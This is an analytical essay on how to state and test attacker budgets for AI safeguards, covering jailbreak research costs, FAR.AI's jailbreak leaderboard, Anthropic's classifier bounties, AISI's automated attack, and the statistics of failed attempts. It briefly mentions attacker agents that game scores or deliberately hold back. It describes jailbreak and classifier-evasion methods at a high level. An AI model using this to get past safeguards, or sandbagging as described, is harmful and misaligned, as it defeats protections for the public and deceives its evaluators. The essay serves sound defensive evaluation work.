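The run against OpenAI's safeguard model shows how much the choice of unit matters. Its 100 experiments came to 10^17 operations, against 3 × 10^17 for one finished attack. The researchers gave each agent five A100 GPUs. An A100 can perform about 3 × 10^14 operations per second at best, so assume that it achieves 10^14 in practice and rents for $2 an hour. The research then takes 1,000 seconds of GPU time and costs 56 cents. One finished attack takes 50 minutes and costs $1.67. (The researchers used newer GPUs for the final attacks, which this estimate ignores.)

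The research would cost more than 56 cents, because the attacker also pays for the GPUs while they sit idle as the agent reads, thinks and writes code. Experiments took 19 minutes on average in one GPT-5.5 run and 4.5 minutes in another. If each experiment takes 10 minutes, 100 experiments occupy five GPUs for almost 17 hours.

*Claudini* gives no token count for the safeguard run, so the table uses the count from the GPT-5.5 run on random targets, which was 260 million. The assumed average price is $2 per million tokens, which allows for discounts on text the agent has already read.

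| Item | Quantity | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in 100 experiments | 17 GPU-minutes | $0.56 |
| Five GPUs for the whole run, including those operations | 83 GPU-hours | $167 |
| Agent tokens | 260 million | $520 |
| One finished attack | 50 GPU-minutes | $1.67 |
| The finished method on 40 test queries | 33 GPU-hours | $67 |

On these assumptions the research costs $687, three-quarters of it for tokens. Operations on the target model, the only part that the experimental budget measures, account for less than a thousandth of the cost. The agent's own computation is probably also larger than that of the experiments. If the agent uses 100 billion parameters per token and has to process only a tenth of the 260 million tokens afresh, it performs about 5 × 10^18 operations, 50 times as many as the experiments.

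Tokens would cost less than the GPUs if the average token price were below 64 cents per million. The researchers paid for subscriptions instead, $200 for Claude Code and $100 for Codex, so the GPUs may have been their larger expense. At $100 an hour, a person who spends seven hours setting up and watching the run would cost more than the agent and the GPUs together, not counting the work of assembling 33 published methods into a library.

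Repeated use spreads the research cost over more attacks. An attacker who uses the method 40 times pays about $17 in research per attack, ten times the cost of running it. At about 400 attacks, the research cost per attack equals the running cost. The developer should therefore estimate how many users or products one method could reach.

### A specification for the email filter

The table uses invented but plausible quantities to complete the earlier claim about the filter (200 expert hours, a 10% limit on success and at most a 5% chance of exceeding that limit). Prices for GPUs, tokens, accounts and people are the same as above, and each query costs one cent.

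| Entry | Specification | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and threshold | The assistant carries out a harmful instruction from an email, on more than 10% of 500 goals that the attackers have not seen; a program checks its actions | |
| Access | For research, the filter's code and weights, and the assistant's responses; for use, only the ability to send email | |
| Knowledge of the defense | The complete design and settings | |
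| Starting library | All attacks and code public on December 1, 2026, and a list of the testers' private attacks; any open-weight model as a surrogate | |
| AI agents | One closed and one open-weight agent, with versions; internet, code and GPU access; a log of refusals | |
| Expert hours | 200, from people who have broken a published defense | $20,000 |
| Agent tokens | 2 billion | $4,000 |
| Compute | 500 hours on an A100 | $1,000 |
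| Queries | 50,000 emails to the attackers' own accounts | $500 |
| Accounts and flags | 200 accounts, which the developer closes under its usual rules | $1,000 |
| Calendar time | Six weeks | |
| Run budget | One email per goal, at most 1,000 words, with no view of the response | |

One attempt costs $26,500 in total, and testers need to repeat it with the full budget each time to support the 5% figure. People account for three-quarters of the cost. If agents could replace half of the expert hours at a tenth of the price, the same research would cost $17,500. This possible drop in cost is a reason to date the claim.

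Whether a tested budget of $26,500 is enough depends on how many companies use the filter. In the earlier example of stolen emails, a method earns the attacker about $4,900 if one company uses the filter and $49,000 if ten do. The tested budget is more than five times the first sum, but with ten companies an attacker could afford nearly twice as much research as the developer has tested.

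## Running the test and turning the result into a number

The specification for the email filter describes one research attempt costing $26,500, and the claim is about the chance that such an attempt succeeds. The developer therefore has to run several attempts, check that any failures came from a strong filter rather than weak attackers, and work out what the number of failures implies about that chance.

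### Running the attempts

Before the first attempt, the developer freezes the specification, the filter and the assistant behind it. A patch during the test creates a new defense, so failed attacks on the old version no longer count.

The attackers should develop their method on one set of harmful goals, and the developer should test it on goals the attackers have never seen. *Claudini* attacked OpenAI's safeguard model by optimizing every method on a single harmful query and then trying it on 40 others.

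| Method | Loss on the development query | Loss on new queries | Success on new queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO (published) | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| I-GCG (published) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| MAC (published) | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| Agent's best method, run 1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent's best method, run 2 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

TAO had the lowest (best) development loss but did worst on new queries. A tester who picked methods by development loss would have submitted TAO and underestimated the attacker by 50 percentage points.

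The 75% and 80% are probably a little too high, because each is the score of whichever version from its run did best on the 40 new queries. Among a hundred versions, some will do well on 40 queries by luck. A budget test should use three sets of goals: one for development, one for choosing which version to submit, and one that the developer uses only once, on the submitted version. The last set should be large. If a method's true success rate is 10%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 40 goals and 2.6 with 500.

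Each attempt starts from the same library, and its attackers cannot see notes from other attempts. The developer logs how much of each entry in the specification the attackers have used and their best score so far. An attempt ends when the attackers submit a method or use up any entry in the budget. The rules should also cover when people may step in, for example if an agent gets stuck or games its score.

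The developer has to set the number of attempts in advance and count every attempt that starts. If each attempt has a 20% chance of breaking the filter, six attempts in a row will all fail about 26% of the time. A developer who can start again after each break without reporting it will eventually get six failed attempts in a row.

### Checking that a failure is informative

The developer needs a positive control to check whether the filter survived only because the attackers were weak. The attackers get the same budget against a target the developer knows to be breakable, ideally without knowing which target is the control. If they fail there too, their failure against the new filter is weak evidence that it is robust.

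The control should be about as hard to break as the claim says the filter is. Breaking a filter that a student once broke in an afternoon only shows that the attackers are as good as that student. For a claim about 200 expert hours, a better control is a filter that took experts 150 hours to break, provided that nobody has published the break, because an agent could then copy it from its library. Such a control takes as much work as a real attempt, so developers will be tempted to use an easy one.

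In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tried a check that needs fewer resources on image classifiers. They run a large pool of attacks, record the smallest successful change that any of them found for each picture, and measure how close a smaller set of attacks comes to those results. For one way of measuring the size of a change, their sets of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of 13 defenses with 4,000 queries per picture, and on all 13 with 12,000. Testers of the email filter could first run every attack in the starting library. If the new method fails on goals where an old one succeeds, the research went badly. The check cannot reveal a weakness that the whole pool misses.

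More spending should also produce more success, at least on the control. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, ran the same gradient attack on 42 image models, first with 10 steps and then with 200. One model's accuracy under attack fell from 60.1% to 8.4%, while another's fell by only 2 points. Accuracy after 10 steps did not predict which models would collapse (rank correlation −0.006). A good predictor was how much further 10 steps had pushed each picture toward a wrong label than a single step had (correlation 0.81).

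This experiment varied the run budget, but its lesson also applies to the research budget. The log should include partial progress, such as the filter's suspicion score for each email, as well as whether the email got through. If the best attack's suspicion score is still falling when the money runs out, a slightly larger budget might well have broken the filter. A flat score is more reassuring but not conclusive, as the late success against Data Sentinel showed.

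People also need to check the automated judge. The best-documented example is in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on FAR.AI's July test of commercial models. The judge in that test counts a response as a success only if it complies with the request, stays on topic and contains enough of the harmful content on a checklist. Members of the red team labeled 600 responses by hand, then took a second, blind look at the 84 cases where they and the judge disagreed. They sided with the judge in 18 of these. By the revised labels, the judge had counted 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

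Those misses matter because FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal only if the judge counts a success on at least 75% of a domain's goals. If the judge misses 23.6% of a jailbreak's successes, the jailbreak must work on about 98% of the goals to score 75%. The overall miss rate may be higher, because the team checked roughly equal numbers of accepted and rejected responses from the two weaker models, while in the full test the judge rejected far more responses than it accepted. Of the rejected responses the team checked, 28% were real successes. For the stronger models, the team checked 200 random responses from slightly older versions and found no successes, so there is no sign that the judge missed a break there.

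An AI attacker can also fail because it refused or did not try hard. While preparing their test, Timm and colleagues used open-weight models to rate harmful requests because proprietary models often refused. Counting refusals would miss an agent that submits weak attacks without refusing. One test is to give the same agent the same filter with a harmless goal, such as making the assistant reply with a fixed word. If the agent gets past the filter for the harmless goal but not for the harmful one, it may be holding back. Another possible explanation is that the assistant refuses the harmful request, so the testers should check by sending that request with the filter off.

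### Risk-compute curves

Once a method exists, testers can measure how success grows with the computation spent on running it. Ehghaghi and colleagues do this by letting an attack make up to λ steps on each of N harmful requests, stopping at the first success. The risk at λ is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded:

R(λ) = (1/N) · Σ 1[request i succeeds within λ steps]

The cost is the average computation per request, counting only the steps that the attack actually took:

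C(λ) = (1/N) · Σ (cost of the steps on request i, up to λ or the first success)

Plotting R against C as λ grows gives the risk-compute curve. The computation needed for 50% success is

C₅₀ = the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ 0.5

and the average efficiency is the area under the curve divided by the largest cost:

AE = (1/C_max) · ∫ R dC

Suppose each step costs 10 units, and an attack on four requests succeeds at step 1, at step 2, at step 4 and never. With two steps allowed, it has succeeded on half of the requests. It took one step on the first request and two on each of the others, so C₅₀ is (10 + 20 + 20 + 20)/4 = 17.5 units. This is an average per request, and each success cost 35. With four steps allowed, the risk is 75%, the average cost is 27.5, and the average efficiency is about 0.31. (The formula gives a number without units, but Ehghaghi and colleagues report efficiency per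 teraFLOP, or trillion operations, so they must divide by computation once more.)

The table shows attacks with nearly the same success rate but very different costs. GCG is a gradient attack. In PAIR, a second model rewrites the prompt after each response. Tulu3 Base has not been trained to refuse.

| Model | Attack | Success with ten queries | Cost of 50% success (teraFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
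| Tulu3-8B Base | GCG | 100% | 59.3 |
| Tulu3-8B Base | PAIR | 100% | 11.2 |
| Tulu3-8B Base | Templates | 100% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | PAIR | 99% | 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR | 97% | 38.9 |

The three attacks on Tulu3 look equally good by success rate alone, but GCG takes more than six times as much computation as the templates. The two Qwen models also look equally weak, but the larger one takes 2.5 times as much computation to attack. These ratios are safer to use than the absolute figures, because by the stated formula and text lengths, even one template step against Tulu3 should take at least 30 teraFLOPs.

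Average efficiency is useful for comparing attacks that never reach 50% success. Neither GCG nor PAIR reached that level against Tulu3 after the model's first stage of further training, so C₅₀ is infinite for both, but PAIR was seven times as efficient as GCG. Two models' curves can also cross, in which case their ranking depends on the budget tested. Under PAIR, Qwen3-4B resisted better than its safety-trained version at low budgets but worse at high ones.

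The curve covers only the run budget. It starts after somebody has invented the attack, so it leaves out the cost of inventing it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, has the same limit. In November 2026 it listed the chance of breaking the chemical-weapons safeguards in one attempt as 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If tries were independent, an attacker would have even odds of success after 12 tries against Gemini and 50 against GPT. Neither figure measures how much work it would take to develop a better attack. To measure that, testers need to plot the success rate of the best method so far against research spending, which they can do from the logs of their attempts.

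### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI's test comes closer to measuring research cost, because its price covers the search for a working jailbreak. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and forums. Twenty-three are core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 are additions such as a false claim of authority, 17 transform the text or turn it into an image, and 6 are scripted follow-up messages. There are more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 variants at random, spread evenly over the core strategies, and one experienced red-teamer wrote another 500.

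Running every variant on all 360 harmful goals would have cost too much, so the team filtered the variants in three stages. The goals covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

1. Each variant tried 8 goals in each domain and went on in that domain if it succeeded on at least half.
2. The survivors tried 24 other goals, again with a threshold of half.
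3. The remaining variants tried the domain's full set of 72 goals, and those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random variants | Universal, of 500 expert variants | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

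As a baseline, the team gave each model every goal ten times without a jailbreak. Grok complied at least once on 15 of the 360 goals, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude on none. Nearly all of the attacks' success therefore came from the jailbreaks.

The expert's variants were universal far more often than the random ones: 77% compared with 6.3% against Grok, and 46% compared with 1.8% against Gemini. The expert was not tailoring attacks to a model and had to use every core strategy equally often, and would probably have done better without these constraints. Random and expert variants tended to succeed against the same models in the same domains (a rank correlation of 0.93), which suggests that random search is good enough to identify the domains where a weak model is vulnerable.

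It is less suited to judging a strong one. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because they cost too much to run on so many variants and goals. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop improving. The exclusion therefore matters most for the two models that scored zero.

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent on random search, about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, by the number of jailbreaks found. These prices leave out the work of collecting 67 techniques and building the software to combine them, as FAR.AI notes in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). In a budget claim, the toolkit is therefore part of the attacker's starting knowledge, and the price covers only the search from there. The announcement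 also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report contradicts this, since neither the random nor the expert variants produced a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### Deriving the cost of one jailbreak

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first. They imagine an attacker who tries the variants in random order, each on 8 goals. If a variant succeeds on at least 4, the attacker tries it about a hundred more times to confirm that it is reliable, and stops at the first one that passes.

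The number of confirming tries comes from a standard calculation. The attacker wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak whose true success rate is 75%, and at least an 80% chance of recognizing one whose rate is 85%. This takes

n = ((1.645 · √(0.75 · 0.25) + 0.842 · √(0.85 · 0.15)) / 0.10)² ≈ 103

tries, including the first 8. The expected cost of finding a jailbreak is then

cost = c · [8 + s · (103 − 8)] · (V / W) · D

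Here c is the price of one try, and s is the share of variants that pass the first screen. V is the number of variants, W is the number expected to pass both tests, and D is a correction for similar jailbreaks. As an invented example, suppose a try costs 5 cents, 10% of variants pass the screen, and 40 of 1,000 would pass both tests. Each variant takes 17.5 tries on average, or 88 cents, and the attacker goes through 25 variants, which costs $22 in total. If D is 5, the estimate rises to $109.

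D is large when the successful variants share most of their techniques. If ten equally good jailbreaks overlap by half with one another, they count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8 distinct ones, and D is the denominator, 5.5. If an attacker draws variants in random order and 40 of 1,000 work, the expected number of tries to find the first is the same whether the 40 are alike or not. Timm and colleagues argue that a cluster of jailbreaks is harder to find than the same number scattered, but that isn't true for this attacker. Similarity does matter to the developer, who may be able to block the whole cluster with one fix.

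By this second method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. The choice of method can change the order of domains. In its announcement, FAR.AI named cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but by the second method cyber, at $206, is the most expensive of the four domains where the search found a universal jailbreak for Grok. Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini by both methods.

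### No success in 1,000 tries

When no variant works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. But a thousand failures do not prove that success is impossible. If each try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If p were above 0.3%, the chance of seeing no successes would have been less than 5%, so testers can be 95% confident that p is lower. With no successes in n tries, the upper limit on p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

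Assuming independence is reasonable for FAR.AI's random variants, because a computer drew them from a fixed collection and no result affected the next draw. If the random draws represent the collection fairly, the 0.3% limit would still allow 300,000 working jailbreaks in a collection of 100 million combinations.

The rule also gives a lower bound on cost. If n tries cost X in total and all fail, the average cost of finding a success is at least X/3, with 95% confidence. FAR.AI puts this lower bound at $14,200 for its unbroken cases, which seems much too high for the attacker it describes. The figure matches the cost of trying 334 variants (1,000 divided by 3) 103 times each, at 41 cents a try. But against a well-defended model, an attacker who screens on 8 goals would discard almost every variant after 8 tries, so 334 variants would cost only about $1,100. Timm and colleagues give the same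 $14,200 for an attacker who doesn't screen, although screening cuts the cost of breaking Grok or Gemini by a factor of 4 to 11.

With the lower limit, the data would still rank Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol well above the other two. The data would establish a gap with Grok of about tenfold in chemistry and less in the other domains where it was broken. The "hundredfold" in FAR.AI's summary would go beyond the evidence, though the true gap could be that large or larger. The limit is also an average price, so an attacker could pay less. If 0.3% of variants worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100.

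For a budget claim, the thing to count is whole research attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the chance of a break per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

To support the filter's 5% figure with this confidence, the developer would need 59 failed attempts, at a total cost of almost $1.6 million, which few developers will pay. If agents alone made the attempts, at the $687 estimated for a *Claudini* run, all 59 would cost about $41,000, but the result would apply only to that kind of attacker and that much smaller budget.

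### Why attempts, and not tries, are the unit

A tester can't avoid this expense by counting the 50,000 emails in one attempt as 50,000 independent tries. Attackers learn from their failures, so the 50,000th email may have a far better chance of success than the first. The rule of three, which would put the chance below 0.006% per email if the tries were independent, therefore doesn't apply.

*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of learning. Its attacker is a language model that trains on the results of its own tries while it attacks a request. With 120 tries per request, it succeeded on 72.4% of requests on average, compared with 55.9% for an attacker that drew 120 samples without learning. If the attacker that doesn't learn failed all 120 tries on a request, the rule of three would put its chance of success at no more than 2.5% per try, but that limit would not hold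 for an attacker that learns.

The number of tries can also overstate how much an attacker has learned. An agent that sends 1,000 near-copies of one failing email learns little more than it would from sending one.

Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of generated inputs and waits for a crash. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) concludes that a fuzzer finding nothing in 300 hours is little or no evidence about the flaws that remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting how many fish appear in both, but this method requires independent samples, which fuzzing does not provide. It is also hard to tell whether two crashes come from the same flaw.

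*STADS* (2018) gives more reason for hope. It estimates the chance that the next input makes the program do anything new, whether or not it crashes. Since a new flaw would show up as new behavior, this chance is an upper limit on the chance of finding one. In one example, the estimate after 100 hours was about 2 in 100 million, though it could change by orders of magnitude within seconds. Testers of an AI defense could similarly count new kinds of partial success, such as new ways to lower the filter's suspicion score. If an attempt was still turning these up when its budget ended, the attackers had not run out of ideas.

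Treating each attempt as one observation solves the problem of learning within attempts. An agent may learn as much as it likes, as long as the next agent starts without its notes. The developer can also record when each attempt succeeds. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, do this for individual harmful requests, giving an automated attacker up to ten strategies per request. If T is the first strategy that works, the discovery curve is

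Dis(k) = Pr(T ≤ k)

and the sum of Dis(1) to Dis(10) summarizes how early the breaks come. If half of the requests break on the first strategy and the rest never do, the sum is 5. If the same half break only on the tenth, it is 0.5, although the final success rate is 50% in both cases.

For a budget claim, time to first break is measured in research spending instead of the number of strategies, and each attempt contributes one measurement. Suppose that of six attempts on the filter, one breaks it at $5,000 and another at $12,000. A third stops at $8,000 because the provider closes the agent's account, and three reach the full $26,500 without a break. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, counts the interrupted attempt only up to the point where it stopped. Five of six attempts got past $5,000 without a break, and three of the four still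 running got past $12,000, so the estimated chance that the filter survives a $26,500 attempt is 5/6 × 3/4 = 62.5%. The estimated chance of a break is therefore 37.5%, slightly above the 33% from assuming the interrupted attempt would never have broken the filter. This estimate is valid only if the interruption was unrelated to the agent's progress. If the provider closed the account because the attacks were becoming dangerous, the true chance of a break is higher.

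The same data can show whether attackers are learning. Talokar and colleagues calculate the hazard, the chance of a break at each stage among the cases that have survived so far:

h(k) = Pr(T = k | T ≥ k)

Independent tries would produce a constant hazard. A rising hazard suggests that attackers are improving and that a larger budget would be much more dangerous. A falling hazard is harder to interpret, because the attackers may be running out of ideas or the easiest targets may have broken first, leaving the hard ones. Talokar and colleagues compare cases within the same harmful request partly for this reason.

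These curves are of little use when every attempt fails, because there are no breaks from which to estimate a hazard. Even a curve with breaks ends at the largest budget tested, so extending it from $26,500 to $50,000 would be a guess.

Repeated runs also can't correct for a blind spot that all the attackers share. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that a statistical guarantee from fuzzing covers only the flaws that the fuzzer could have found, so it applies to attackers with a similar tool. If a phone app crashes only when the battery is low, and the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, it will never find the flaw, however many times it runs. Likewise, fifty-nine runs of one AI agent put a limit only on that agent's chance of success.

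Using different agents helps, but perhaps less than their names suggest. In *Claudini*'s experiment with random tokens, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, which come from different companies, independently had the same idea. To make a claim about agents in general, the developer must treat each kind of agent as a single observation. Even if the filter survives every run by four kinds of agent, as many as 53% of all such agents might still be able to break it. If all 20 runs with each of the four fail, the developer can report a limit of 14% for each agent separately, but should not combine the 80 failures into a limit of 4% for attackers in general.

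## How budgets have been stated for deployed safeguards

Since at least early 2025, developers and government testers have reported how many hours, queries or dollars were spent attacking real products. These statements omit much of what a full budget claim needs, but several are old enough to compare with what happened next.

### More than 3,000 hours

Anthropic protects its Claude models with filters called Constitutional Classifiers. In the original design, one classifier screened the user's message, and another screened Claude's answer during generation and could stop it partway. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content.

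They tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. They invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimate that 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks by the classifiers. The group ranged from experienced testers to newcomers. Participants got a description of the system and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered all ten. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well on a checklist of harmful details as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions.

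Sharma and colleagues estimated participants' hours from usage logs. They divided each person's log into short slots, counted the slots with any activity, and calibrated the total against participants' own estimates, collected in a survey that paid $50 per response. This gave 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The advertised "over 3,000" hours reflects the low end of that interval. Even that may be too high, since participants may have overstated their hours.

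The total averages about 26 hours per active participant. If each participant counts as one attempt, 183 failures put a 95% upper limit of 1.6% on the chance that a similar person would succeed with similar effort. This is good evidence about people who attack the system for a few days, but much weaker evidence about someone who works on it for months. The total doesn't distinguish many short attempts from a few long ones. The pay may also have discouraged long attempts, since Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, and most of the work earned nothing.

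The result also depends on the threshold for success. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain, but the bounty required success on all ten questions. Nine reports succeeded on at least seven, so a threshold of seven would have produced nine breaks instead of none. Some of those nine were probably not very useful to an attacker, because the most successful participants had mainly learned to exploit the grading, for example with very long answers that picked up points incidentally.

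One report did seem to answer all ten questions. The researchers traced its success to a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer, and they did not count the report as a break. Excluding it is reasonable if the claim is about the classifier, but not if the claim is about the product, since an attacker can use the answers whichever component failed.

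The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so nobody could have deployed it. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. On synthetic jailbreak prompts, this version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The attack budget of thousands of hours therefore applies only to the prototype, and the robustness of the deployable version was stated only as a success rate on those prompts.

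### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a system with these classifiers to public attack for a week. Attackers had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the challenge and its results, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats with the system.

Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and it paid the four winners $55,000. If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could again have reported that nobody had succeeded. Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day, so participants had no offer of payment during the first two.

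This result is compatible with the bounty's, although it looks like a reversal. If universal jailbreaks are found at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, a test of 4,720 hours will find none about 28% of the time. The two systems may have been equally strong, and the first test may have found none by chance.

Anthropic gives two reasons why the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix the weakness. Both points are fair, and a budget claim should specify these details of the attacker's access.

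### The successor system

In May 2025, Anthropic replaced its bounty with an invitation-only one for the classifiers on Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports what testers found in four successive designs. It classes a finding as "high-risk" when one attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. A universal jailbreak must get all eight answered at that level.

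| System | Queries by testers | High-risk findings | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Running cost (original design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, two classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

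With further searching, testers found four more universal jailbreaks in the original design. They estimated that these took an average of 27 hours each, about as long as the average participant had spent in the first bounty. The only universal jailbreak found in the second design took 100 hours.

The production system first checks traffic with a probe, a classifier that needs very little compute and reads the protected model's internal activity as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The full system refuses 0.05% of traffic and uses 3.5% as much compute as the original classifiers. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and made one high-risk finding, which took 30 hours.

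Cunningham and colleagues compare the designs by findings per thousand queries, because the amount of testing differed so much. By this measure, the production system is almost four times as robust as the original. But at the original's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced only 3.7 findings on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of one or none. At the third design's rate, that chance is nearly half. These calculations treat the queries as independent, which they are not, so the true uncertainty is larger. The cost savings are well established, but the gain in robustness over the third design could easily be noise.

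The hours are not quite comparable either. For the last two designs, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the questions, and gave testers sample questions with their checklists. Cunningham and colleagues found that the samples made testers more efficient, so an hour in the later tests probably counts for more.

According to a footnote about the third design, no participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak, but expert testers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty, with 569,000 queries, therefore missed universal jailbreaks that a different kind of attacker could find. The production system's clean record comes from the same kind of bounty, with about a third as many queries.

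### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports how long its own experts need to break a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) mainly compares two leading models released six months apart. AISI's testers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long. By then, they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

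The second model was clearly harder to break, but the factor of 40 is not a ratio of research budgets. On the first model, the tester found and applied an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes mostly reflects what was in the starting library and includes almost no research. On the second, the testers had to develop a new attack. If nobody had published the old attack, the first model might have taken hours too.

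A time to success also supports a different conclusion from a count of hours survived. Seven hours is an upper limit on what these experts needed for that model, not on what other attackers would need, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. The figure also excludes the extensive knowledge its team had already gained from years of such attacks and from working with the companies that build the safeguards. Still, at $100 an hour, 7 hours of expert work costs $700. A developer who advertises thousands of hours of failed attacks may have a product that one well-prepared specialist can break within a working day.

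In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's team, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". On one model, the team needed about 5 hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so a single time for the model would mean little without the topic. Among recent models from different companies, some took 30 minutes and others 5 hours.

These differences come mostly from how much a company has invested in defenses. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its robustness, so a developer can't assume that next year's more capable model will take at least as long to break.

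Anthropic reports that American and British government testers built a universal jailbreak that evaded the company's usual detection, and that it responded by reworking the design of its safeguards instead of patching one vulnerability. The change was good for users, but it made any earlier budget figure obsolete because that figure described the old system.

### An automated attack for $330

In February 2026 AISI announced an attack that runs without human guidance. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the attacker has black-box access and learns only whether the safeguard blocked each query. AISI withheld the attack texts, the code and some details of the algorithm.

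| Target | Queries | Cost | Average score on new harmful questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5%, or 68% with better prompting |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% |

The scores measure how many of the technical details on a checklist appeared in the answers. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak, and that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had succeeded against these classifiers. AISI automated only the attack on the classifiers. To get past the models' own refusals, which it describes as much the easier part, it added a basic jailbreak that people had found.

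The $330 is the cost of running the finished method once against Anthropic's safeguard. Each run produces a jailbreak that works on many questions, so using it again costs very little. Inventing the method took months of research and development. If that work took 500 hours at $100 an hour, it cost $50,000, about 150 times the $330. Reproducing the method took a researcher at a leading company several weeks, even with AISI's help.

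The 3,700 hours of the public challenge had produced one universal jailbreak, which did not indicate that a machine could find another for the price of a cheap laptop. One reason is that the hours came from short attempts, averaging 11 hours per person in the challenge and 26 in the bounty. Many short attempts are not equivalent to one long attempt with the same total hours, because a specialist team working for months can build tools and keep pursuing ideas through weeks of failure, which nobody will do in 11 hours.

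Another reason is that a program can send far more queries than a person can. A person typing one message a minute without stopping would need 15 months to send 660,000 of them. An attack that learns very little from each query is therefore impractical by hand, but practical for a program when each query costs a twentieth of a cent. Human testers would rarely have tried such an attack, however many of them Anthropic had recruited.

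Human hours still have some value as evidence. AISI's months of work were also human hours, and many attackers will be less skilled and less patient than its team. The human tests were informative about attackers who resembled the testers, but they could not support a claim about attackers in general. The large number of hours made that limit easy to overlook.

### Whether flags and bans belong in the budget

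Developers can reasonably object that AISI got the $330 figure using accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The attack triggers the safeguard repeatedly, and AISI acknowledges that these flags would probably have led to the closure of ordinary accounts. It advises developers to monitor patterns across many queries, because a defense that judges each exchange separately will struggle to stop this kind of attack.

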